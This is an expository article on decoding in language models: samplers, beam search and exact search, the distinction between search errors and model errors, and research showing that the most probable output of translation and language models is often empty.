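# Does unwanted language model behaviour come from the learned distribution or from the decoding procedure?

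## What do the model and the decoder each contribute to an output?

Given an input, such as a question or a sentence to translate, a language model assigns a probability to every text that could come next. A second component, the decoder, uses those probabilities to produce the single text that a user reads. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines decoding in this way and distinguishes it from training and from the wording of the prompt.

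Training determines the model's probabilities. Engineers choose the decoder separately, often by setting one or two numbers, and can change it without changing the model. Either the model or the decoder may therefore be responsible for a bad output. A chatbot that repeats one sentence forever may have learned to repeat itself, or it may have learned reasonable probabilities that its decoder handles badly. Engineers need to know which in order to choose between retraining the model and changing the decoder's settings. The distinction also matters for safety testing, because a test with one decoder may reveal little about how the same model behaves with another.

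### How a model assigns a probability to a text

Models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, plus a special token that ends the text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. With 50,000 of them there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, far too many for any model to list. The model therefore computes only the probability of the next token given everything before it, and the chain rule of probability supplies the rest:

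P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the input, y₁ to yₙ are the output tokens, and yₙ is the end token. If "cats" has probability 0.2 as the first token, "sleep" has 0.1 after "cats", and the end token has 0.5 after "cats sleep", then the text "cats sleep" has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. Every factor is below 1, so each added token makes a text less probable. The probability of an empty output has only one factor, the probability that the end token comes first.

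The neural network gives each token a score, or logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three tokens have scores of 3, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Softmax never yields exactly zero, so every possible text, however bad, keeps some probability. The learned distribution is the full set of probabilities that a trained model assigns to all possible outputs for a given input.

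### The decoders

The simplest decoder is plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling. It draws each token with the probability the model assigns it, appends the token to the text and repeats until it draws the end token. By the chain rule, the finished text is an exact draw from the learned distribution over whole texts.

Most other samplers alter the token probabilities before each draw. Temperature is a number T that replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and then renormalises, meaning that it rescales the results to add up to 1:

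p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T)

This is the same as dividing every logit by T before the softmax. The probabilities of the three tokens above become 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2% at T = 0.5, and 54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2% at T = 2. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and as T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%.

Truncation removes improbable tokens before the draw and renormalises what is left. The case for it rests on arithmetic that Aboulalaâ sets out. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Three rules are common:

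- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

A fixed k fits some positions badly. Aboulalaâ notes that it keeps k − 1 implausible candidates after "The capital of France is" and may exclude good ones after "The story begins with". The other two rules adapt to the position. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) explains that the min-p cut-off rises with the model's confidence.

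Other decoders search for the mode, the single most probable complete output, instead of sampling. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss the mode because the most probable first token may not begin the most probable text. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the best finished one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives two to five as a typical number for current models. Exact search is guaranteed to find the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, made it feasible for translation models. Adding tokens can only lower a text's probability, so their program abandons a partial output as soon as it becomes less probable than the best complete output found so far.

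Some procedures work on whole outputs. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes two that choose from a batch of candidates. Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. The scorer usually gives a proxy score, an imperfect automatic measure of quality such as a reward model's rating. A reward model is a second model trained to predict what people like. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the candidate that is on average most similar to the model's other samples, by a chosen measure of similarity, so it doesn't need a quality scorer.

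The power distribution raises the probability of each complete output to a power and renormalises. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this is different from sampling at low temperature. A token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that could follow from it. Low temperature raises that sum to a power, whereas the power distribution raises the probability of each text to a power before adding them. Compared with low temperature, the power distribution therefore favours tokens with a few very probable continuations over tokens with many less probable ones.

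Aboulalaâ reports that, as of 2026, conversational products no longer use beam search and normally sample with temperature and top-p. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs default to a temperature of 1, while DeepSeek documents a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the settings they use in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and several leading models now run only with their preset sampling settings.

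### A model with 1,000 good answers

A small invented model shows how much the choice of decoder can matter. For one question, it assigns probability 0.0998% to each of 1,000 good answers and 0.2% to one bad output, the empty answer. The good answers begin with ten different opening tokens, a hundred answers to each, and the second token determines which of the hundred it is. Each opening therefore has probability 9.98%. The empty answer is the mode, about twice as probable as any single good answer, but the good answers together are 499 times as probable as the empty one.

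| Decoder | How often it returns the empty answer |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Never |
| Beam search, 10 partial outputs or fewer | Never |
| Beam search, 11 or more | Always |
| Exact search | Always |
| Plain sampling | Once in 500 draws |
| Temperature 0.5 | Once in about 25,000 |
| Temperature 2 | Once in about 72 |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | Never |
| Top-k with k = 50 | Once in 500 |
| Power distribution, exponent 2 | Once in 250 |

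Greedy decoding picks one of the ten openings because each has a probability of 9.98% at the first token, compared with 0.2% for the empty answer. Exact search compares complete answers and returns the empty one, because its 0.2% is higher than the 0.0998% of the most likely non-empty answer. Beam search returns a non-empty answer with a beam width of 10 but the empty one with a width of 11, which is just enough to keep it after the first step. Top-p sampling excludes the empty answer if p is at most 0.998, since the ten openings already cover 99.8% of the probability. Top-k sampling with k = 50 keeps it, because there are only eleven possible first tokens.

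The last row of the table supports Karan and Du's distinction. Halving the temperature squares the token probabilities, which makes the empty answer fifty times rarer because each opening has the combined probability of a hundred answers. Squaring the probabilities of complete outputs instead makes the empty answer twice as common.

The output of minimum Bayes risk decoding depends on how similarity is measured. If it is measured by shared words, an empty answer is not selected, because it has no words in common with the good answers. If only exact matches count and the calculation uses the model's full probabilities, the procedure selects the mode, the single most probable output, which here is the empty answer.

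### Search errors and model errors

The standard terms for attributing errors to the decoder or the model come from machine translation research. A search error occurs when the decoder fails to find the model's most probable output, and a model error occurs when the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines both terms similarly, and *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017) explains why counting these errors is useful. Many search errors would make a better search algorithm worth building, while few would mean the effort should go into the model.

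In the invented example, a model error and a search error cancel out. The model error is that the model ranks an empty answer above every good one. The search error is that greedy decoding always misses this most probable output, so the user gets a good answer. Better search would make the output worse because it would find the empty answer. Stahlberg and Byrne found the same model error in real translation models, which often rank the empty translation first.

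Published counts of search errors are hard to compare because researchers define them differently. Stahlberg and Byrne count one whenever the decoder misses the top-scoring output, whether or not that output is correct. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021), which studies models that solve mathematical problems, counts one only when a correct solution has a much higher probability than the output returned. In the example, greedy decoding always makes a search error under the broad definition and never under the narrow one. On one set of problems in that study, the reference solution scored below the top beam-search candidate in 91.6% of failures, so perfect search would not have fixed those failures. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) likewise counts a search error only when the correct transcript outscored the output, and reports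 such errors in at most 1% of cases. A low count under a narrow definition is good evidence that better search would not help, but it is not evidence that the decoder found the top-scoring output.

The vocabulary also fits sampling poorly, because sampling is not meant to find the mode. When plain sampling returns something other than the mode, as it does 499 times in 500 in the example, it is working correctly. Also, a model error need not be a failure of training. If 0.2% of the answers in the training data were blank, a model that learned the data perfectly would still rank the empty answer first.

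### Three tests for locating a fault

The swap test consists of changing only the decoder and checking whether the fault disappears. It takes little effort and requires no theory of what the model ought to have learned. If the fault disappears, the old decoder was a necessary part of the cause.

Good output does not show that the model's probabilities are right, because a decoder can hide errors in them. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proves that truncation can do this. Suppose a model gives every legitimate token at least 95% of its true probability. The legitimate tokens then have at least 95% of the total probability, so the illegitimate ones together have at most 5%, and removing every token with a probability of 5% or less removes all of them. It also removes any legitimate tokens in that range. The output improves, but the errors remain in the model and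 can affect the output of a different decoder.

The sampling test checks whether the fault appears in plain samples more often than it should. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) explain that training fits a model to examples, so samples from the model should reproduce the statistics of those examples, and if they do not, the fit is poor. The mode is a single and perhaps very rare outcome, so a short mode does not imply that the model underestimates the average length of a translation. Eikema and Aziz therefore compared samples with human translations on sentence length, word frequency and word order.

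Judging whether a model produces something more often than it should requires a standard. Held-out human text can provide one for sentence length, while a developer may set the standard for weapon-building instructions at zero, regardless of what the training data contained. The test also needs enough samples. If a fault occurs once in 500 samples on average, it takes about 1,500 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

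The perfect-model test is to consider whether a perfectly trained model would show the fault under the same decoder. No one can run this test on a real system, but one can often work out the answer. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) take a sentence with 20 equally good translations and let one of ten bad outputs replace the true translation in a fraction ε of the training examples. A perfect model gives each good translation probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so a bad output becomes the mode once ε passes one third. This threshold falls as the number of good answers grows, and is about 0.1% with 1,000 good answers and a single bad output, as in the invented example.

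Sampling, by contrast, can reproduce mistakes that the most probable output would avoid. Yoshida and colleagues also imagine stories of 100 words in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. Plain samples from a perfect model would contain ten mistakes on average, while its mode, the single most probable story, would contain none. The result of the perfect-model test therefore applies only to the particular decoder and data tested.

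The three tests can disagree, as in the 1,000-answer model. Suppose that exact search returns the empty answer and that 0.2% of the training answers were blank. Switching to greedy decoding removes the fault, plain samples contain blank answers at the same rate as the data, and a perfect model would also return the empty answer under exact search. All three results count against the decoder. Now suppose that the training data contained no blank answers. The swap test gives the same result, but plain samples now contain blank answers that the data did not, and a perfect model would never return one. Two tests count against the model and one against the decoder. These results are compatible because the tests examine different aspects of the same failure, and changing either the model or the decoder would fix it.

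The training data are a separate possible cause. In the version with blank training answers, the model has learned exactly what it was given, and deleting the blanks before training would fix the fault under every decoder in the table.

A scorer can also cause unwanted outputs. Suppose that a model gives an empty answer in 0.2% of plain samples, and that best-of-n draws 100 of these samples and selects one using a flawed proxy score that rates the empty answer above all others. About 18% of batches contain at least one empty sample, so users receive an empty answer about 18% of the time. Welleck and colleagues describe the general problem as over-optimisation, in which selection returns an undesired output that happens to score well. The swap test would correctly attribute the increase to the decoder, but this is too coarse to guide a repair. Keeping the 100 samples and replacing only the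 scorer separates the scorer's effect from that of the rest of the decoder. With a scorer that ranks the empty answer last, best-of-n would return it only if all 100 samples were empty.

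## Does a more thorough search produce better translations?

In 2017 several research groups reported that searching harder for the most probable translation often made neural translation systems worse. In older statistical systems, which built translations out of phrases, a wider beam found outputs with higher model scores, and these were usually better translations. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems from the University of Edinburgh on eight language pairs. In almost every case, quality fell once the beam passed a width that ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) also reports that moderate beams beat greedy decoding and that very wide ones did worse.

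### BLEU and the effect of length

Most of these studies measure quality with BLEU, which compares a system's translations with human reference translations. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, give the formula, which can be written as:

BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − 1/r)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the system's words that also appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The first factor is a penalty for short output, where r is the length of the system's translations divided by the length of the references. Without it, a system could score well by producing only a few words that are likely to be in the reference. The penalty removes 14% of the score at r = 0.87 and 63% at r = 0.5. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

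Part of the decline under wide beams therefore comes from the penalty, but the penalty reflects a real loss of content. Yang, Huang and Ma point out that a translation only 75% as long as the reference must be missing something.

They explain the shortening in two steps. A wider beam keeps more partial translations, so it is more likely to include one that ends early. Short candidates then tend to score highest in the final comparison, because every extra token lowers a translation's probability. In their Chinese–English system, the first finished candidates appeared earlier as the beam widened.

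### An early attempt to count search errors

A wider beam usually finds more probable translations. If those are worse, the model must be ranking some bad translations above good ones. In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, Niehues, Cho and colleagues tried to measure how much of the problem came from the model and how much from the search. They compared a single German–English model with a stronger ensemble, which averages the predictions of several saved versions of the model. They used beam search to generate 50 candidate translations per sentence from each system, then had each system pick the candidate to which it gave the highest probability from the other's list. If the single model had done much better with the ensemble's list than with its own, its search might have been missing good translations.

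On TED talks, the single model scored almost the same with its own list of translations (31.96 BLEU) as with the ensemble's (32.09). On telephone conversations, the ensemble's list raised its score from 34.63 to 35.94, mainly because that list lacked some bad translations to which the single model gave high probabilities. Poor search was rarely the cause, since the ensemble's list contained a translation that the single model considered more probable than any on its own list in only 2.5% of sentences. Its own list held the more probable choice in 90.7%. Niehues and colleagues concluded that search was good enough and that the models needed improvement.

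However, their method could not detect every search error. Beam search produced all the lists, so the method could not count a translation as missed if beam search never reached it.

### How exact search works

Stahlberg and Byrne closed this gap with exact search. Their program proceeds as follows:

1. Run ordinary beam search and record the probability of its output. The mode must be at least this probable, so this value serves as a lower bound.
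2. Start again from an empty text and add one token at a time, following each branch to its end before trying the next. This is called depth-first search.
3. Abandon a partial translation when its probability falls below the bound, since all its continuations would be less probable still.
4. Whenever a complete translation beats the bound, raise the bound to that translation's probability.
5. When no branches remain, return the most probable complete translation found.

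At each step the program tries the end token first, so it evaluates the empty translation before any other. If beam search returns a translation with probability 0.0001 and the empty translation has probability 0.0005, the bound immediately rises fivefold, and the program can abandon most other branches after a few words.

### What exact search found

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the program on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test, using a standard Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

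| Decoder | BLEU | Sentences in which it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search with a width of 100 took ten times as long as with a width of 10 and still missed the model's most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. BLEU fell at large widths because the translations became too short.

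Beam search with a width of 10 never returned an empty translation, so it made a search error in every sentence whose mode was empty. Those sentences account for about nine tenths of its search errors. It did fairly well on the remaining sentences, finding the mode about seven times in eight. This helps to explain why Niehues and colleagues counted so few search errors, because most of the outputs that beam search missed would not have appeared on any of their lists.

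Other networks had the same fault. The most probable translation was empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger Transformer. The larger Transformer also produced the best translations under beam search, at 31.7 BLEU, but it came from a highly tuned competition entry, so its size may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Results were worst for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens. A full translation of a long sentence needs many tokens, and each token lowers the translation's probability. The next section covers why models give an immediate end token as much probability as they do.

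### Is length the whole problem?

To test whether the empty translation was a special case, Stahlberg and Byrne next required every translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. Many of the new modes were still far too short, with a cluster between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length. The model was thus biased towards short translations in general, not just the empty one. These runs were slow, and the researchers abandoned any sentence that took more than a day, so the result covers 73% of the test set.

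They then restricted exact search to translations of a single fixed length. On the 48.3% of sentences for which they could complete these runs, beam search with a width of 10 scored 37.0 BLEU. Exact search also scored 37.0 when restricted to the length of the beam search output, and it scored 37.9 when restricted to the length of the human reference. So exact search reduced translation quality only when it could choose between translations of different lengths.

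A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the logarithm of a translation's probability by its number of tokens. Suppose the empty translation has a log-probability of −8 and a good translation of 20 tokens has −12. The empty one wins on total score, but the good one wins on average score, at −0.6 per token compared with −8. This average can rise as a text grows, so the original rule for abandoning branches no longer works. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore kept a separate bound for each possible length. On the same 48.3% of sentences, they obtained these BLEU scores:

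| Decoder | Without length normalisation | With length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam search, width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Length normalisation recovered most of the BLEU that exact search had lost, but exact search still did not beat ordinary beam search with a width of 10. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation corrects the length but does not fix the underlying model. The remaining gap is only 0.6 BLEU, though, measured on less than half of the test set. They rely more on the objections that normalisation has no justification in probability theory and may need retuning for each beam width.

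Yang, Huang and Ma had more success with a different correction. A small network predicts how long the translation should be, and the decoder adds a fixed reward for each word up to that length:

score = log P(translation | source) + reward × min(actual length, predicted length)

On their Chinese–English development set, a beam of 5 without length correction scored 36.5 BLEU and produced translations 13% shorter than the references. With the reward, the score was 39.5 at widths of about 15 and 40.1 at widths of about 40, and the translations were only 2% to 3% too short. Wider search helped once the decoder had corrected the length, but quality could still fall at even greater widths. Koehn and Knowles found that, with length normalisation, the best widths were mostly between 30 and 50 and quality fell beyond them.

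Replacing exact search with beam search removes the empty translations, so the swap test from the previous section points to the decoder as the cause. Stahlberg and Byrne nevertheless blame the model, arguing that a good model should not rank an empty translation first. Eikema and Aziz, whose argument a later section examines, hold that the mistake is looking for the most probable translation at all.

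### The ten most probable translations

The mode is a single output, so two models can both have the empty translation as their mode and still differ in everything else. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) therefore extended exact search to find the k most probable translations. The program keeps the best k complete translations found so far and uses the least probable of them as the bound. In most experiments k was 10.

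The researchers also reversed the swap test by varying the training while keeping the exact decoder the same. With a standard English–German Transformer, the most probable translation was empty for 64.7% of sentences. Without label smoothing, a training technique that reserves a little probability for every token in the vocabulary, the figure was 34.9%. Adding a model's own translations of the training sentences to the training data reduced it to 0.9%. Training therefore has a large effect on how often the most probable translation is empty. With ordinary beam search, however, the three models performed similarly, scoring 27.2, 26.8 and 28.1 BLEU.

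Removing the empty modes did not make the models' rankings reliable. Yan and colleagues took the ten translations each model considered most probable and compared their order by probability with their order by COMET, a neural quality metric that agrees with human judgements better than BLEU does. The model's order was little better than a random shuffle. Among random samples from the model, however, more probable translations tended to be better, so the models could roughly separate good translations from bad ones.

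The same study measured how much beam search benefits from missing the most probable outputs. On a quality scale where 0 is an average translation and 100 a strong one, the ten most probable translations from a standard Chinese–English model scored −74.7, while the ten from beam search scored 19.5. Across models of different sizes, beam search's advantage ranged from 78 to 103 points. The order within each list was about equally poor, so the advantage came from finding better candidates, not from ranking them better.

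### Output in the wrong language

Wide beams can also cause a fault that has little to do with length, in which a multilingual translation model produces text in a language other than the target language specified in its input. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, studied this fault in language pairs absent from the model's training data.

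| Beam width | German–French: BLEU | German–French: wrong language | Czech–German: BLEU | Czech–German: wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3 | 23.1% | 15.4 | 12.3% |
| 10 | 16.1 | 31.7% | 15.0 | 17.4% |
| 20 | 14.3 | 41.4% | 14.2 | 22.0% |

Across twelve translation directions, the average rate of wrong-language output rose from 22.9% at a width of 5 to 31.3% at a width of 20. The rate rose from 39.9% to 62.7% for French–German but stayed at about 2% for Estonian–Romanian.

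Nearly all the wrong outputs were either in English or close copies of the source sentence. When the target is German, the model gives the first English word a low probability but gives the English words that follow it high probabilities. In one French–German example, a beam of 5 dropped the English candidates after a few steps. A beam of 20 kept them, and by the seventh step an English candidate ranked first. The model gave the finished English sentence a higher probability than the German translation from the beam of 5, so the narrower beam had again hidden a model error.

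Training data may explain some of the copying. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) cites earlier work that traced part of the harm from wide beams to training examples whose "translation" was a copy of the source. Yang, Huang and Ma objected that such copies occur only in datasets of European languages, whereas wide beams also harm Chinese–English translation. Copies in the training data can therefore explain only part of the harm, although they fit many of the wrong-language outputs well.

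Length normalisation does not fix this fault, since the decoder in these experiments already applied a length penalty. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli instead left the translation model unchanged and added a second score at each step, from a small program that identifies the language of the text so far. This reduced the average rate of wrong-language output from 22.9% to 7.7% on one dataset and from 65.8% to 25.3% on another.

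### Translation by large language models

Most of these findings describe specialised translation systems from 2016 to 2021, but many current systems prompt or fine-tune a general language model. Beam search remains a reasonable choice for translation, even though chat products no longer use it. Wang and colleagues note that it performs well when output length is fairly predictable, as it is in translation.

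The evidence on language models covers only narrow beams. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for German–English translation. A beam of 5 scored 41.6 on BLEU and 83.9 on COMET, while sampling at a temperature of 0.1 scored 39.2 and 83.5. Beam search increased the overlap with the reference wording, which BLEU measures, but made little difference to COMET, which better reflects meaning. They suggest that the old problem with beam search may not apply to large language models.

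Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*. With NLLB-200, a specialised model that covers 202 languages, widening the beam to 7 improved translation from English into about half of 124 target languages. The best width therefore depends on the language, as Koehn and Knowles had found with far fewer languages. Hirak and colleagues also tested Tower+, a 9-billion-parameter language model trained further for translation. Wider beams raised the probability of its outputs most in languages it does not officially support, but a more probable output is not necessarily a better one. Widths of 5 or 7 are also too small to show whether a beam of 100 would worsen language models' translations, or whether their most probable translation is often empty.

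Research on reasoning suggests that whether a wider search helps depends on how the candidates are ranked. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used beam search to choose among whole reasoning steps, testing three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions. When they ranked steps by the model's own average token probability, widening the beam from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and barely changed it for Qwen. When they ranked steps with a separate model trained to judge correctness, the same widening raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

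They explain this by treating each score as a candidate's true quality plus a random error. With more candidates, it is more likely that a bad one receives a large error in its favour. If one candidate is better than the rest by a margin Δ and the errors have standard deviation σ, they predict that search can stop helping beyond 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²) candidates. This threshold is between two and three candidates when Δ equals σ, and about 16 when Δ is 2.33σ. The theory only partly fits translation, because the bias towards short outputs is systematic rather than random. A decoder can correct a systematic bias directly, which is why Yang, Huang and Ma could benefit from wider beams by using a length reward.

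## Why is a model's most probable output so often empty or useless?

An empty output is the most probable output when the probability that the end token comes first is higher than that of any single complete answer. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) point out in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* that this can happen because the empty output has too much probability or because the good answers have too little. Different researchers have blamed the way models build up probabilities token by token, particular training choices, and faulty training data.

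### Committing to a probability at the first token

Current models are locally normalised, which means that the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1 at every step. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, argue that this makes early mistakes permanent, a problem known as label bias. If a model gives an opening too much probability, later steps cannot reduce it, because the probabilities of all the continuations must add up to the probability of the opening.

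Their example is a program that translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word. From "un" alone, it cannot determine whether the English needs "a" or "an". Suppose it gives "a" 60% and "an" 40%. "A helicopter", "a chopper" and "a whirlybird" then share the 60%, at 20% each, while "an autogyro" gets the whole 40%. This makes "an autogyro" the most probable translation, although greedy decoding would still start with "a".

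The end token is the extreme case because nothing follows it, so the empty output keeps all the probability that token receives. In one of Murray and Chiang's examples, a sentence about British rowers, the empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step. By the third step, the correct translation was already less probable than the empty one. To prevent this, the model would have to estimate at the first step how probable the whole translation will be, and give the end token a lower probability.

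With a beam width of 1,000, Murray and Chiang's Russian–English translation system returned nothing for 37.3% of sentences, and its BLEU score was 3.7, compared with 24.9 at a width of 10. Adding a fixed reward for each word raised the score to 25.7. Engineers usually add such rewards to the decoder, but Murray and Chiang regard them as repairs to the model.

Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, trace the problem to the training objective. Suppose the correct reply has ten tokens and the wrong reply is just the end token. The difference between their log-probabilities has two parts:

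log P(correct) − log P(wrong) = [log P(first correct token) − log P(end token)] + sum of log P(each later correct token)

The second part is always negative, and it becomes more negative as the reply gets longer. Training increases the first part, but further increases bring little benefit once the correct first token is clearly ahead. Regularisation, which keeps the model's parameters small, then stops the gap from growing enough to offset the later tokens. Sountsov and Sarawagi examined the errors of models that predict replies on Reddit and in film subtitles. In 27% of the Reddit errors and 21% of the subtitle errors, the correct reply was more probable at the token where it diverged from the predicted reply, but less probable overall.

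Local normalisation need not cause this bias, because the chain rule is exact. Sountsov and Sarawagi accept that the bias would vanish with infinite data and model capacity. In their artificial test, the model learned the correct gap without regularisation, and the gap became negative only under strong regularisation. Their explanation therefore applies to imperfectly trained models.

### Label smoothing and the shared end token

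Label smoothing trains a model towards probabilities that differ from the true ones. At the usual setting of 0.1, the training target is 90% the true distribution and 10% an even spread over the vocabulary. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022) derive the effect on long texts in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*. Even where only one next token is possible, a perfectly fitted model gives it a probability of about 0.9, so a text of n tokens can have a probability of at most about 0.9ⁿ. An empty translation is just the end token, which with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens always receives at least 0.1/32,000, or about 0.000003. Because 0.9¹²¹ is smaller than that, any translation of more than about 120 tokens must be less probable than the empty one.

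Most sentences are much shorter than 120 tokens, so this limit cannot explain most empty modes. Liang and colleagues also found that smoothing accounts for only part of the harm from wide beams. On English–German translation with a beam of 200, removing the effect of smoothing during decoding raised BLEU from 37.2 to 38.0, and a correction much stronger than their theory requires raised it to 39.3. When they trained a model without smoothing, its BLEU still fell from 40.3 with a beam of 4 to 38.2 with a beam of 200.

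Shi and colleagues measured how smoothing affects the probabilities of empty and correct translations. In their German–English system without smoothing, the empty translation had an average log-probability of −8.94, and correct translations averaged −0.40 per token. At that rate, a correct translation of 20 tokens totals −8.0, making it more probable than the empty one. With smoothing, the averages fell to −9.41 and −0.51, so the same translation totals −10.2 and is less probable than the empty one. Smoothing made the empty translation slightly less probable but lowered the probability of the correct one more. On 200 test sentences with a beam of 512, smoothing raised the share of empty outputs from 43% to 52.5%.

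Shi and colleagues attribute the 43% to the use of the same end token for sentences of every length. The model must give this token a probability close to 1 at the right position and close to 0 everywhere else, but it still gives the token some probability at positions where it never occurred in training. The first position was one of these, because the researchers had removed every empty sentence from the training data. The end token should therefore have been among the least probable first tokens, yet it ranked far from the bottom.

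To test this, they gave sentences of each length their own end token, while still using label smoothing for the other tokens. The share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. Making sentence lengths more predictable, by removing English–German training pairs with less common lengths, also reduced the share, from 42.5% to 1%.

In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, Peters and Martins (2021) replaced softmax, which gives every token some probability, with entmax, which can give a token a probability of exactly zero. The resulting translation models rarely gave the empty output a nonzero probability. Label smoothing made the problem of empty outputs worse with either function.

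### How a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode

These experiments show that training choices can produce empty modes, but not that better training would always prevent them. Yoshida and colleagues argue that better training would not prevent them if the data are contaminated. The earlier example of a sentence with 20 good translations is one case of their general result.

Suppose that an input has M equally likely good outputs, and that one of K equally likely bad outputs replaces the good one in a fraction ε of the training examples. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/M and each bad output ε/K. A bad output is the mode when:

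ε/K > (1 − ε)/M

Multiplying both sides by KM gives εM > K − εK, and so:

ε > K/(K + M)

In the earlier example, M is 20 and K is 10, so the threshold is one third. A scientific abstract has far more good versions. If the writer makes 100 independent choices between two options, there are 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, and with 10 bad outputs the threshold is about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰.

Suppose one training example in a trillion is bad, and each bad output has a probability of 10⁻¹³, while each good abstract has a probability below 10⁻³⁰. Exact search on a perfect model would always return a bad output, but plain sampling would return one only once in a trillion draws. By the perfect-model test, the causes are therefore the data and the decoder, not the model.

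Whether a model's most probable output is bad depends on how varied the bad outputs are as well as how common they are. An empty output, a copy of the input and a stock phrase are each a single text, so the probability of each failure is concentrated on one output, and a search for the most probable output may select it even when the failure is rare. The probability of a good answer is split among many texts, whose number multiplies with every additional choice. The probability of an empty output would therefore have to fall exponentially with answer length to keep it from becoming the most probable output.

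### How contaminated are real training data?

For the doctoral thesis *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) looked for this kind of contamination in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament translations often used for training. In about 0.39% of its 1.9 million German–English pairs, the German side has text but the English side is empty. At that rate, the empty translation is the most probable output for any sentence with more than about 255 equally likely good translations. Eight independent choices between two wordings are enough to give a sentence 256 translations.

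However, engineers usually delete empty pairs before training, as Shi and colleagues did. Yoshida accepts that a model trained this way is making an error if it still gives the empty output some probability, but suggests that truncated translations could cause that error. For example, one Europarl pair gives just "And" as the translation of a German clause about how song lyrics continue. A model trained on translations that stop after one word may generalise to translations that stop before the first. Separate end tokens for each length would also make this generalisation harder, so Shi and colleagues' result fits both explanations.

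The contamination argument shows that a bad mode is not sufficient evidence of a bad model. Whether contamination caused a particular bad mode depends on the training data.

### The exact modes of language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search from translation to general language models. They reduced the memory the search needs so that a model with 7 billion parameters would fit on a single graphics processor. They tested the base model LLaMA-7B and two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco.

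| Model | Inputs | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT, Chinese–English translation | 2,002 sentences | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, fine-tuned to write the last sentence of a story | 1,571 stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | The same 1,000 instructions | 16.0% |
| Guanaco | The same 1,000 instructions | 7.7% |

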